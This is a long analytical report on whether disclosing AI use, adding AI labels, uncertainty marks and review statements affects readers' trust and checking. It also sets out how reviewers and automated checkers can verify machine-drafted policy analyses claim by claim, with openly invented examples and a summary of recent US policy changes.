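Authors who disclose that they used AI usually lose some trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined this loss across many kinds of work in *The transparency dilemma*. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an article from the researchers' university, that trust fell in all 13 of their experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that AI had been used for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves.

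In their follow-up article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026), Schilke and Reimann define trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person's actions. They argue that when a person discloses AI use, the work seems to depart from normal practice, suggests less effort, and may no longer reflect the person's own judgement. In their experiment, disclosure lowered participants' opinions of the work on all three points and, as a result, their trust.

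These doubts don't directly concern whether a particular statement is true. An analyst who used a model to improve the wording may have checked the sources more thoroughly than a colleague who wrote every word. Readers who know nothing else about the two drafts may still be right to be more careful with the model-assisted one, since a person who types a reference has usually seen the source.

Trust fell even further in the experiments when someone else exposed the use of AI, so a person deciding whether to disclose it has to weigh a certain loss against a larger but uncertain one. Suppose readers' trust in an analyst is 100 points if they never learn about the AI, 82 if the analyst discloses it and 70 if a colleague exposes it. If the probability of exposure is *p*, an analyst who says nothing can expect 100 − 30*p* points, which is less than 82 only if *p* is above 60 per cent.

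These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem with relying on authors to label their own work. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty may encourage people to hide their AI use and punish those who follow the rules. Managers can make hidden use more likely to be exposed by recording who used which tool, or they can reduce the penalty by treating disclosed use as normal. Ober reports that the researchers favour treating AI use as normal and legitimate.

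Labels can also reduce belief in the text. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments from 2022 with more than 4,000 participants, in which people trusted news stories labelled "AI-generated" 7 to 14 percentage points less. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found what they call an "AI penalty" in an experiment with 547 people, both when AI wrote the whole message and when a person wrote it with AI's help.

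A label that makes readers doubt a text helps only if the text is false. Altay and Gilardi (2023) found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the headlines without human supervision. A minister who discounts a correct intelligence warning about an attack because of such a label may fail to prepare for it.

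### Why a label may leave persuasion unchanged

Other research found that an AI label made almost no difference to how far a text changed readers' minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read one of four messages arguing for a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all four. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

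The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. The table compares the change in support between groups.

| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |

The experiment cannot rule out a small effect. A label that reduced support by 1.73 points, the lower end of the first interval, would remove about 18 per cent of the average gain. But the experiment does rule out that most readers dismiss a text once they know AI wrote it. Nearly 95 per cent of the participants who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older participants, however, responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

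The label also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was. This result conflicts with the 2022 news experiments. People may have become more used to AI by the summer of 2024, when Gallegos and colleagues collected their data. The description "expert AI model" may also have made the text seem more credible than a plain "AI-generated" label would, and readers may judge a policy argument differently from a news story.

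An AI label can lower readers' trust in an author without making the text less persuasive, because readers can judge the argument separately from its author. Suppose a report labelled as machine-drafted argues that Norland will probably hold a landing exercise, because it has done so in seven of the past ten years and has moved its landing craft to the usual port. A minister who reads it may think less of the analyst for using a model and may ask someone else next time. But the minister can still see the reasons and has no other explanation for why the craft moved, so the report still raises the minister's estimate of the likelihood of an exercise.

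Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that their messages, which relied on evidence and expert opinion, may persuade readers whoever presents them. A label might matter more for a personal story, whose force depends on the teller having lived through it. The researchers also chose policies on which few people held firm views. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study that also fits their explanation. Readers in that study found articles with an AI label less trustworthy but still rated them as accurate and fair, and a list of the sources used reduced the loss of trust.

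This account combines results from separate experiments. Schilke and Reimann asked about people who disclosed their use of AI, but the AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment named no human author, so there was no one for readers to trust less. A direct test would show the same readers the same report, then measure both their trust in its author and their agreement with its conclusion.

The result also doesn't show whether labels help people reject errors, because the researchers corrected the known factual mistakes in the messages before using them. To test this, an experiment would have to put true and false claims in the same labelled text and measure readers' belief in each.

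### AI labels and checking

Prajod and colleagues came closest to measuring whether a label makes people check. They had 40 people, recruited around a research campus, read short political and lifestyle articles that GPT-4o had edited or largely written. Nobody saw a label in the first session. In the next two, one group saw a one-line AI label on each article, and the other saw a detailed label that also described what AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

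After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. They also rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the article was, for a combined score of up to 15. After each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

| Label | Articles for which readers checked the source | Trust in the article | Readers who would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10.3 | 50% |
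| One line | 42% | 10.4 | 44% |
| Detailed | 46% | 9.9 | 28% |

Readers checked more often when they saw a label, and the one-line label did not reduce their trust. That would be a good result for an office, which wants readers to open the sources and still use the report. Checking increased most for political articles that AI had only lightly edited, where the share of checks rose from 29 per cent without a label to 64 per cent with the detailed one.

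Several features of the experiment weaken this result. The session without labels always came first, so participants may have checked more later because they were used to the tokens. Some said in interviews that they had spent a token to see how the system worked or because they had reached the last article. The most common reason for spending one was interest in the topic, which 22 people gave, while only four mentioned the use of AI. A token revealed only the name of a news organisation and a headline, so participants could see where an article came from but could not compare its claims with the source.

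Six of the original 40 participants said they had not noticed or read the label in at least one session, although the researchers had told everyone to read it. Prajod and colleagues left these six out of the analysis. In an office, such people would still be among the readers, and nobody would tell them to look at the label.

### Uncertainty marks on individual claims

A mark on a specific claim shows readers where to start checking. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in one of the early experiments in Blanchard and colleagues' review, tested expressions of doubt in answers from a search tool for medical information. The doubt was worded either in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", or impersonally. The researchers recorded how accurately people answered and how much they said they had relied on the tool. Accuracy is the more useful measure, because people can be satisfied with a tool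 that misleads them. In another experiment in the review, users of an AI search tool reported a better experience even when they made less accurate decisions.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) later found that people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording of the model's explanations matched its internal confidence. People's confidence in the answers also came closer to the model's actual accuracy. General warnings rarely improve discernment in this way. But the improvement depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which may not be the case when the error comes from a planted story.

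Bo and colleagues tested software that coloured words to which the model had given a low probability. Strong red marked words with a probability below about 37 per cent (a log probability below −1). On the LSAT questions, participants who saw the colours followed bad advice 38 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw plain advice. They also seemed to follow good advice less often (52 per cent compared with 66), but that difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of good to bad advice followed did not improve significantly.

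Participants who saw the colours also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without colours. Bo and colleagues suggest the highlighting was too confusing to use well. They also cite earlier research in which highlighting reduced over-reliance during information searches, so the effect may depend on the task.

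The probability a model gives a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model might give "forty" and "40" low probabilities because either would fit, although both state the same number. It might also give a very high probability to the name of a journal that never published the cited article. Colours based on these probabilities show where the model could have written something else, which is often a matter of style.

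A more useful label would describe the evidence for a claim, for example that it rests on one source, that the author inferred it, or that nobody has compared it with the cited page. The American analytic standards already require authors to explain the uncertainty in their major judgements, and such a label would extend that practice to ordinary facts. Blanchard and colleagues report that explicitly telling users that no source data existed influenced their behaviour, but think an organisation's AI adviser is unlikely to provide that statement unprompted. A person or a separate program would have to add it.

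Source citations may help for a similar reason. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), which the review also covers, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or with explanations containing inconsistencies. Readers can use a source to test an answer, even when an explanation makes the answer seem complete. This benefit disappears if readers treat a footnote as proof without checking it. In the research agents' reports, many working links led to pages that did not support the claim.

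### The implied truth effect

Putting warnings on some claims can make readers more confident in the rest, because they assume that someone has checked the unmarked text and found nothing wrong. Researchers who study warnings on false headlines call this the implied truth effect.

Readers can be justified in trusting a claim somewhat more when a checking program leaves it unmarked. Suppose a draft contains 20 claims, five of them false, and the program marks four as doubtful, three of which are false. Of the 16 unmarked claims, 14 (88%) are true, compared with 15 of the 20 claims (75%) in the whole draft.

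| | True claims | False claims | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims before marking | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| The 16 unmarked claims | 14 | 2 | 87.5% |

Suppose a draft contains 20 claims, five of them false, and a program marks four as doubtful, three of which are false. Of the 16 unmarked claims, 14 are true, so a reader is right to raise their confidence in an unmarked claim from 75 to 87.5 per cent. A reader who treats every unmarked claim as verified will accept two false ones, perhaps with less scrutiny than if the draft had no marks. If the program had marked four claims at random, the unmarked ones would on average be no more reliable than before, and readers would have no reason to trust them more. An office therefore needs to know how many errors its marks miss before it tells readers to concentrate on the marked claims.

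The warning experiment by Nahar and colleagues could not detect this effect because each participant saw warnings on all the answers or on none. Bo and colleagues coloured only some words, but they measured whether participants followed the advice as a whole, not whether they believed the uncoloured parts. A suitable experiment would give one group a report with a few marked claims and another group the same report without marks, then compare how much each group believed the claims that were unmarked in both versions.

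AI labels could have the same effect across whole documents. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39 per cent of people who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. If the law required a label on every machine-written text, readers could reasonably assume that a person wrote any unlabelled text. Anyone who left out the label, on purpose or by accident, would benefit from that assumption. In a ministry where some units label their drafts and others don't, readers can infer very little from a missing label, but they may not know that.

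An office can give every claim a status, such as "compared with source", "doubtful" or "not yet checked", so that readers don't have to guess whether an unmarked claim has been checked. The labels take time to add, however, and readers may tire of them just as they tire of warnings.

### Statements that a person reviewed the text

The evidence that a review statement restores trust is weak, even though such a statement seems to address the fear that nobody supervised the machine. Schilke and Reimann tried softer disclosures, including statements that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. Ober reports that trust still declined in all cases.

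In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, readers trusted lifestyle articles less with the detailed label than with the one-line label, even though the detailed label said that human editors had reviewed the article. This does not show that the assurance lowered trust, because the detailed label was also longer and described more uses of AI. Some participants complained that the one-line label did not confirm that a person had approved the article, and 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed label.

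Both experiments measured reactions to a review statement as part of a disclosure, and neither tested whether the statement alone makes readers believe a false claim or skip a check. Readers could easily take "reviewed by an analyst" to mean the analyst had opened every source, when the analyst might only have corrected the grammar. That would repeat the problem of officials approving a report because each assumes someone else has checked it. In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, readers with the detailed label checked sources at least as often as those with the short one, which is mildly reassuring.

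The wording of a review label probably matters. "An analyst compared all 22 cited claims with their sources on 4 May" is more specific than "Reviewed by a human", which could describe almost anything, and a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to ask. Researchers could compare the two labels by adding each to the same report, planting an unsupported claim and counting how many readers open the source.

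### Disclosure as accountability

An AI label can be useful even if it doesn't change how readers react to the text, because it records how the document was made. Investigators can use that record after an error. In Birmingham, a note naming Copilot could have shown the chief constable where the invented match came from before he gave Parliament two wrong explanations.

Recording which model wrote each draft also helps an office learn from its mistakes, because reviewers can count each model's errors and decide where to spend their time. Gallegos and colleagues likewise distinguish transparency from persuasion and mention that labels can help people decide what to read.

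A disclaimer does not transfer responsibility to the reader. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have also punished lawyers who submitted invented citations, and treated the problem as a failure to verify.

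One argument against disclaimers is that they can replace better safeguards. An office can print "may contain errors" on every report and say it has dealt with the risk without checking any of the claims. It may also advertise its tool as reliable, which works against the warning. Two participants in a study by Prajod and colleagues raised a related worry, that outlets could use labels to look transparent while misstating how much AI had done.

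These objections apply much more strongly to a general warning than to a specific record. An investigator learns nothing from a fixed warning, because it appears on good and bad drafts alike. A record that names the model, the passages it drafted and the person who checked them takes more work to produce, but a colleague can test whether it is true. Legal duties to disclose AI use, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, support this kind of checking whether or not a label changes anyone's opinion.

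### Who took part in the experiments

The Nahar, Bo and Gallegos studies each recruited ordinary American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Readers in the Prajod study were students, researchers and other staff. The trial of the ChatGPT warning used medical students, who have professional knowledge but limited experience.

Schilke and Reimann's experiments included legal analysts, hiring managers and investors as well as students, according to the researchers' article on a University of Arizona website. Some of these participants did work similar to that of people who read policy papers. The experiments measured how much participants trusted a person who had used AI, not whether they could find errors in that person's work.

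None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts or government officials reading an assessment. Such readers might do better than the general public because they know the subject and are trained to question sources. Nahar and colleagues think their warning may have worked only because their participants were relatively good at telling true from false, since motivation helps little without knowledge.

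Officials might also do worse than the participants in the warning experiments. They read under deadlines, see the same notices every day, and usually get reports that a colleague has already approved. The participants were asked to judge accuracy or to answer a question correctly, but a minister reads a report to decide what to do about Norland, and may not think about its accuracy unless something on the page looks wrong.

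## Checking a draft claim by claim

A reviewer can check a machine draft in eight steps. The quickest steps come first, and those that check reasoning come last, because correcting a fact can change the conclusion. The assessment below and its sources are invented, and the assessment contains at least one error of each main type.

> Norland owns 40 landing craft, according to Hale's 2025 article in the *Northern Naval Review*. Satellite images published by the Coastal Survey show twelve of them at Port Amsel on 4 May. Norland's navy can land 2,000 troops in a day, as the Tarn Institute's 2024 study found. Three news sites confirm that Norland has cancelled leave for all its marines. Norland is therefore very likely to invade neighbouring Sudmark by the end of June.

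| Step | Question for the reviewer | What it catches in this draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the text into claims | Which parts could be true or false separately? | No error, but the second sentence contains three claims: the number, the port and the date |
| 2. Confirm that the source exists | Can I find it? | Hale never wrote the article (fabrication) |
| 3. Confirm that it is the work named | Do the author, title and date match? | The Tarn Institute's study dates from 2016 (garbled reference) |
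| 4. Run the support check | Does the source bear out every part of the claim, and under what conditions? | The images show the craft at Port Velling (unsupported claim), and the study describes a single landing in calm weather (claim smoothing) |
| 5. Judge the source's reliability | How could the publisher know this? | None of the news sites explains how it learned about the leave |
| 6. Trace corroboration to its origin | Did the sources learn it independently? | All three sites copied one anonymous post, which was false (false source repeated accurately) |
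| 7. Test the inference | What else would explain the facts? | An exercise or repairs (missing alternatives) |
| 8. Compare the likelihood with the evidence | Why this word and not a weaker one? | Nothing in the draft justifies "very likely" (overstated judgement) |

### Splitting the text and finding the sources

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots answer political questions, sets four conditions for a claim that a reviewer can check. The claim must make sense on its own, be specific enough to verify, contain only one verifiable statement, and keep the meaning of the original text. "It can land 2,000 troops" fails the first condition because a reviewer who sees only that line does not know whose navy it describes.

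Splitting a sentence into claims can introduce errors, for example by separating a number from its qualification. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to verify deep research reports, therefore checked whole sentences and counted a sentence as unsupported if any part of it was. This is less likely to distort the meaning, but the writer still has to find out which part is wrong.

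Software can do much of the second step. Rao and colleagues built a link checker that finds dead and probably invented web addresses, but their study did not cover invented quotations or wrong authors and titles. To catch those, a reviewer has to open the source, compare its title page with the reference and search for the quoted words.

Sometimes the reviewer can't open a claim's source because it is behind a paywall or the page is broken. *DEER* (2025), a test of expert reports written by research agents, counts such a claim as a verification "error" rather than as "not supported". An office should keep the same distinction so that a colleague with a subscription knows the claim still needs checking.

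### Support and truth

*CompareDR* (2026), another test of research reports, instructs its checking model to judge whether the cited source supports each claim and, separately, whether all the available evidence does. In the Norland draft, the claim about leave would pass the first check and fail the second.

The same instructions warn against treating findings from different conditions as contradictory. If another study found that Norland's navy failed to land 2,000 troops in a storm, both studies could be right, and the draft should mention the weather.

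People seem to agree much more often on whether a source supports a claim than on whether the claim is true. For *DEER*, two people independently checked 100 claims against the cited documents and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wilde and colleagues had experts judge whether claims were true, using any evidence they could find, and the experts reached only 0.39 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. The size of the gap is uncertain because the claims and statistics differ. A plausible reason for it is that experts differed over how strictly to apply the standard, which Wilde and colleagues found explained most disagreements. For example, experts could accept the same evidence about what governments think of the UN Security Council and still disagree on whether it justified the words "most states".

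For the fifth and sixth steps, a reviewer can grade the source and the information separately and look for the earliest version of the story. Reviewers can also use the instructions that Zhu and colleagues gave to models checking for false documents. The models were told to search for the specific numbers, dates and studies in a claim, to check that the named institution was real, and not to reject a claim merely because it was unfamiliar.

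### Testing the conclusion

Only two facts from the Norland draft remain after the first six steps: twelve landing craft were at Port Velling on 4 May, and the navy once landed 2,000 troops in calm weather. Neither fact helps to tell an invasion from an exercise.

Suppose the reviewer learns that Norland has gathered landing craft every spring for ten years and has never invaded anyone. The formula used earlier for the stranger's coin, (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives an invasion a probability of 1/12, or about 8 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on the American scale. This is only a starting point. The formula suits an unknown coin but probably overstates the risk of something as rare as an invasion. On the other hand, stocks of fuel and ammunition near the port would be a reason to raise the estimate. A corrected draft could read:

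> Satellite images from 4 May show twelve Norland landing craft at Port Velling. Norland has gathered craft for exercises or repairs every spring for ten years, and has invaded nobody in that time. It is very unlikely to invade Sudmark by the end of June. Confidence in this judgement is low because the images do not show whether Norland is also gathering fuel, ammunition or troops.

The reviewer also has to ask what would count against the conclusion and then look for it, because the draft may leave out important evidence, as the Birmingham police report did.

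### Automated checkers

The method of splitting a text into claims and checking each one automatically became established with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It divides a long text into "atomic" facts, each a single short statement, and scores the text by the share that a trusted source supports:

factual precision = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the text

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also starts with atomic facts. It then runs several Google searches on each one and judges the fact from the short extracts in the results. This works best for simple facts that a single extract can settle, but the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread over a long document.

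Huang and colleagues built a checker called DeepFact-Eval for such reports. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and summarises the pages it finds. It then asks detailed questions about each page to recover facts that the summary left out, and searches again if it still doesn't have enough evidence. The researchers compared it with other checkers on 621 claims, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model in each.

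| Checker | Correct verdicts | Sound claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted (estimate) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 41% | about 20% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 99% | about 70% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | 88% | about 20% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76% | 89% | about 40% | $0.21 |

The fourth column is calculated from the paper's other figures. About 59 per cent of the claims were sound, so a program that accepted everything would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE let through about as few unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected most of the sound ones, which would leave a reviewer with a long list of false alarms. GPT-Researcher, a research agent used as a checker, accepted most of the errors.

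DeepFact-Eval would cost about $100 to check a report with 88 cited statements, or $18 if it checked ten claims at a time. Its measured accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because experts settled the benchmark's answers partly by reviewing DeepFact-Eval's own verdicts. Huang and colleagues recognise that this could bias the benchmark towards a checker's style of reasoning, and they plan periodic expert reviews.

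### Agreement with experts

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared a checking model's scores with those of three experts on 120 reports. The model gave each claim 1 point if the cited source fully supported it, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then averaged the points for each report. Its averages differed from the experts' by 0.29 points on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the scores of 14 or 15 claims in every 100 from full support to none would shift a report's average by about that much.

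The model and the experts could disagree more over individual claims than their average scores indicate. If the model wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, its average is the same as the experts'. The researchers also adjusted the model's instructions until its scores came close to the experts' on these same 120 reports, so agreement on new reports may be worse. The model and the experts ranked sets of three reports identically 61 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing, but those rankings covered writing quality and repetition, not factual support.

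In Wilde and colleagues' test, the checker did moderately well on about 300 claims, with an F1 score of 0.69 averaged across true and false claims. It was better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones, and it often rejected claims that the experts had accepted. But senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and judged that 60 per cent were correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

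Part of this disagreement arises because the experts had to mark ambiguous claims as true and use "false" only for clear contradictions. A stricter checker would disagree with them even if it made no mistakes about the evidence. An office should decide how to treat doubtful claims before it compares a checker with its own staff. For a claim about weapons on a ship, a false alarm does much less harm than a missed error.

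### Why a checking model may share the drafting model's errors

A model checking a draft may accept a false claim because it and the model that wrote the draft learned the same mistake from similar training texts, or found the same planted page. Onweller and colleagues also cite research showing that models used as judges tend to favour their own writing.

Wilde and colleagues checked claims with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. This checker marked as false 0.85 per cent of the claims in ChatGPT's answers, which GPT-5.5 had written, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for models from Google, xAI and Anthropic. ChatGPT may have been more accurate, or the checker may have missed errors that its own models also make. Repeating the test with a checker from another developer would help to separate these explanations.

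Shared errors make a second check less valuable than it seems. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and a checker misses 20 per cent of them at random, leaving 20. If 30 of the errors instead come from mistakes that the drafting and checking models share, and the checker misses all of these, it leaves those 30 plus 20 per cent of the other 70, or 44 in total. The office would still believe that the checker catches four errors in five if it had measured that rate on another model's drafts.

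Using a model from another developer may reduce the problem, but not if both models rely on the same false page. Making the checker work from the evidence also helps. *CompareDR* instructs its checker not to rely on memory or treat the report's own text as evidence.

A different search method may help even when the model is the same. Huang and colleagues had three agents review each other's verdicts, and in every pairing the combined result was better than the reviewed agent's result alone. Two of these agents ran on GPT-4.1 but searched differently. The researchers concluded that the result depended more on the evidence the two agents had found than on which one reviewed the other.

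### How many claims to check

An office that cannot check every reference may check a random sample. Take a report like ENISA's, with 26 bad footnotes out of 492. If a reviewer checks 20 of them, the chance that the first is sound is 466/492. If it is, the chance that the next is also sound is 465/491, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives the chance of finding no bad footnote:

466/492 × 465/491 × … × 447/473 ≈ 0.33

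| Footnotes checked | Bad footnotes found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 50 | 2.6 | 6% |
| 100 | 5.3 | 0.2% |

A clean sample of 20 is therefore weak evidence that a report's footnotes are sound. Even if 14 per cent of them were bad, a reviewer who checked 20 would find no bad ones about one time in twenty. These calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad footnote. If the reviewer overlooks 40 per cent of them, the chance of finding none in a check of 50 rises from 6 to about 19 per cent.

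Sampling can show whether a report is generally careless, but it is unlikely to catch an error in any particular claim. A random check of 50 footnotes out of 500 has a 90 per cent chance of missing any given one. The report about the Chinese ship depended on the claim about its cargo, so a sample that missed that claim would have been useless even if it had found three wrong dates elsewhere.

The reviewer should fully check every claim that would change a key judgement or a decision if it were false, and sample the rest. Huang and colleagues similarly chose 40 claims per report for experts to check, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong. Errors can cluster, as they did in the American health department's footnotes on body literacy, so the reviewer should sample each section separately and check the whole of any section where one bad reference is found.

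### Automation bias in military tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people use AI advice in a national security task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received an answer from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their own.

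People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they learn its limits. If that is right, a short course on AI could make officials less careful, but the experiment did not test training, and people who already knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways. Changing an answer was also sometimes the right decision.

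A later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), examined responses to wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent, but these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

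Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. During practice, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and guessing would get about 50 per cent right. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may also explain some of the difference.

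Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because the analysis appears to include many participants who were already right and to count keeping their answer as rejecting the advice. It covers 1,592 trials for the public, close to the 1,560 expected if every easier round with AI advice was included (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9).

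Better drafts may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts may only skim the next one.

### Experts checking research reports

Identifying an aircraft takes seconds, and the evidence is on the screen. Huang and colleagues tested a task much closer to reviewing a policy paper, in which doctoral-level specialists checked claims in machine-written reports on questions from their own fields. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 with deliberate errors.

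Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly, although they knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84 per cent. If the score counted only whether they correctly judged a claim as supported or unsupported, the specialists must have caught between 53 and 73 per cent of the planted errors.

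The specialists then reviewed verdicts and reasons from three checking agents, one after another. Their accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent after the first agent, 85.3 after the second and 90.9 after the third. The table shows the results for the first agent.

| Verdicts before the review | Share of hidden claims | Specialist right after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44.8% | 100% |
| Only the agent right | 28.0% | 80% |
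| Only the specialist right | 16.1% | 83% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The specialists usually kept their own answer when the agent was wrong, but they corrected none of the errors that the agent had also missed. A reviewer should therefore form an opinion on the most important claims before looking at the software's verdict, and should not treat agreement with it as proof.

Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again. Huang and colleagues did not report a comparison group that took a second look without an agent, so the benefit of the agents alone is uncertain.

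### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Experts spent more than 400 hours on the 944 claims in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, or about 25 minutes per claim over all four rounds. The first round, without agents, took roughly two thirds of that time. A difficult claim could take hours.

Checking cancels the time saved by drafting if each claim takes longer than a break-even time:

break-even minutes per claim = hours saved in drafting × 60 ÷ number of claims to check

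| Document | Hours saved in drafting | Claims to check | Break-even time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress, with Emil Michael's figures | 195 | 88 | 133 minutes |
| Policy paper (invented) | 30 | 88 | 20 minutes |
| Short briefing (invented) | 3 | 15 | 12 minutes |

Michael did not say how many claims a report to Congress contains, so this estimate uses 88, the average for reports by OpenAI's research agent. At 25 minutes per claim, a full check would take about 37 hours. The office would still save nearly 160 hours on the report to Congress if Michael's figures are right, but it would lose time on the policy paper and the briefing.

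Most checks in an office should be faster than those in the study, because the specialists searched the wider scientific literature instead of only comparing each claim with its cited page. At five minutes per claim, even the briefing would save time. A fair comparison would also include the time needed to check a human draft, since people misquote their sources too. However, a person who writes a report from the original papers learns more about the subject than a reviewer who reads only the cited passages.

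An office can reduce the work of checking by asking for a shorter draft. If a briefing makes 30 claims but needs only 10 to support its conclusion, removing the other 20 saves more time than checking them faster.

### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text, using patterns such as how predictable the words are. It does not check claims against sources, so its result does not show whether they are true.

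An officer appears to have written the Birmingham police report, so an accurate AI-text detector would not have flagged it, even though it included a football match that Copilot invented. A detector could also flag a paper because a model had polished its wording, even if every claim in it was correct.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor way to choose which drafts to check. Suppose an office has 60 machine-written drafts, 12 with a serious error, and 40 human-written drafts, four with a serious error. Reviewers who check only the flagged drafts will miss the four bad human drafts, and they will still have to read all 60 machine drafts to find the 12 bad ones.

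A detector may be more useful for enforcing a disclosure rule, if a manager treats its result as a reason to ask the author how the text was written. Detectors make mistakes, so the result alone should not count as proof that someone broke the rule. When GPTZero, a detector company, examined KPMG's report, the damaging evidence it found was faulty citations, which any reviewer could have found without a detector.

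## Review rules that organisations have adopted or proposed

Rules on machine-drafted analysis may require an office to tell readers that it used AI, keep a record of how it made the draft, name a person who answers for the text, have someone else review it before release, and correct it afterwards. Some of these rules bind officials or contractors, while others are guidance or unadopted proposals. The most detailed binding rules come from American intelligence, and President Trump revoked part of them in June 2026.

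### What the American revocation removed

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set policy on AI in national security. The White House's companion *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the detailed rules. It prohibited agencies from releasing reports "based solely on AI outputs" without a warning that made this clear to readers. It also presumed that using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence was a "high-impact" use. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic setting, train its operators in how the system fails, and take steps against automation bias. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

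The Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The phrase "associated guidance" almost certainly covers the framework. The memorandum gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on governing AI. Neither body appears to have published one by early October. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so there may be new rules that outsiders cannot read.

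Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes US AI governance more or less cautious. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it offers only "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance, but he considers the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security from the same week. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to speed, and notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability.

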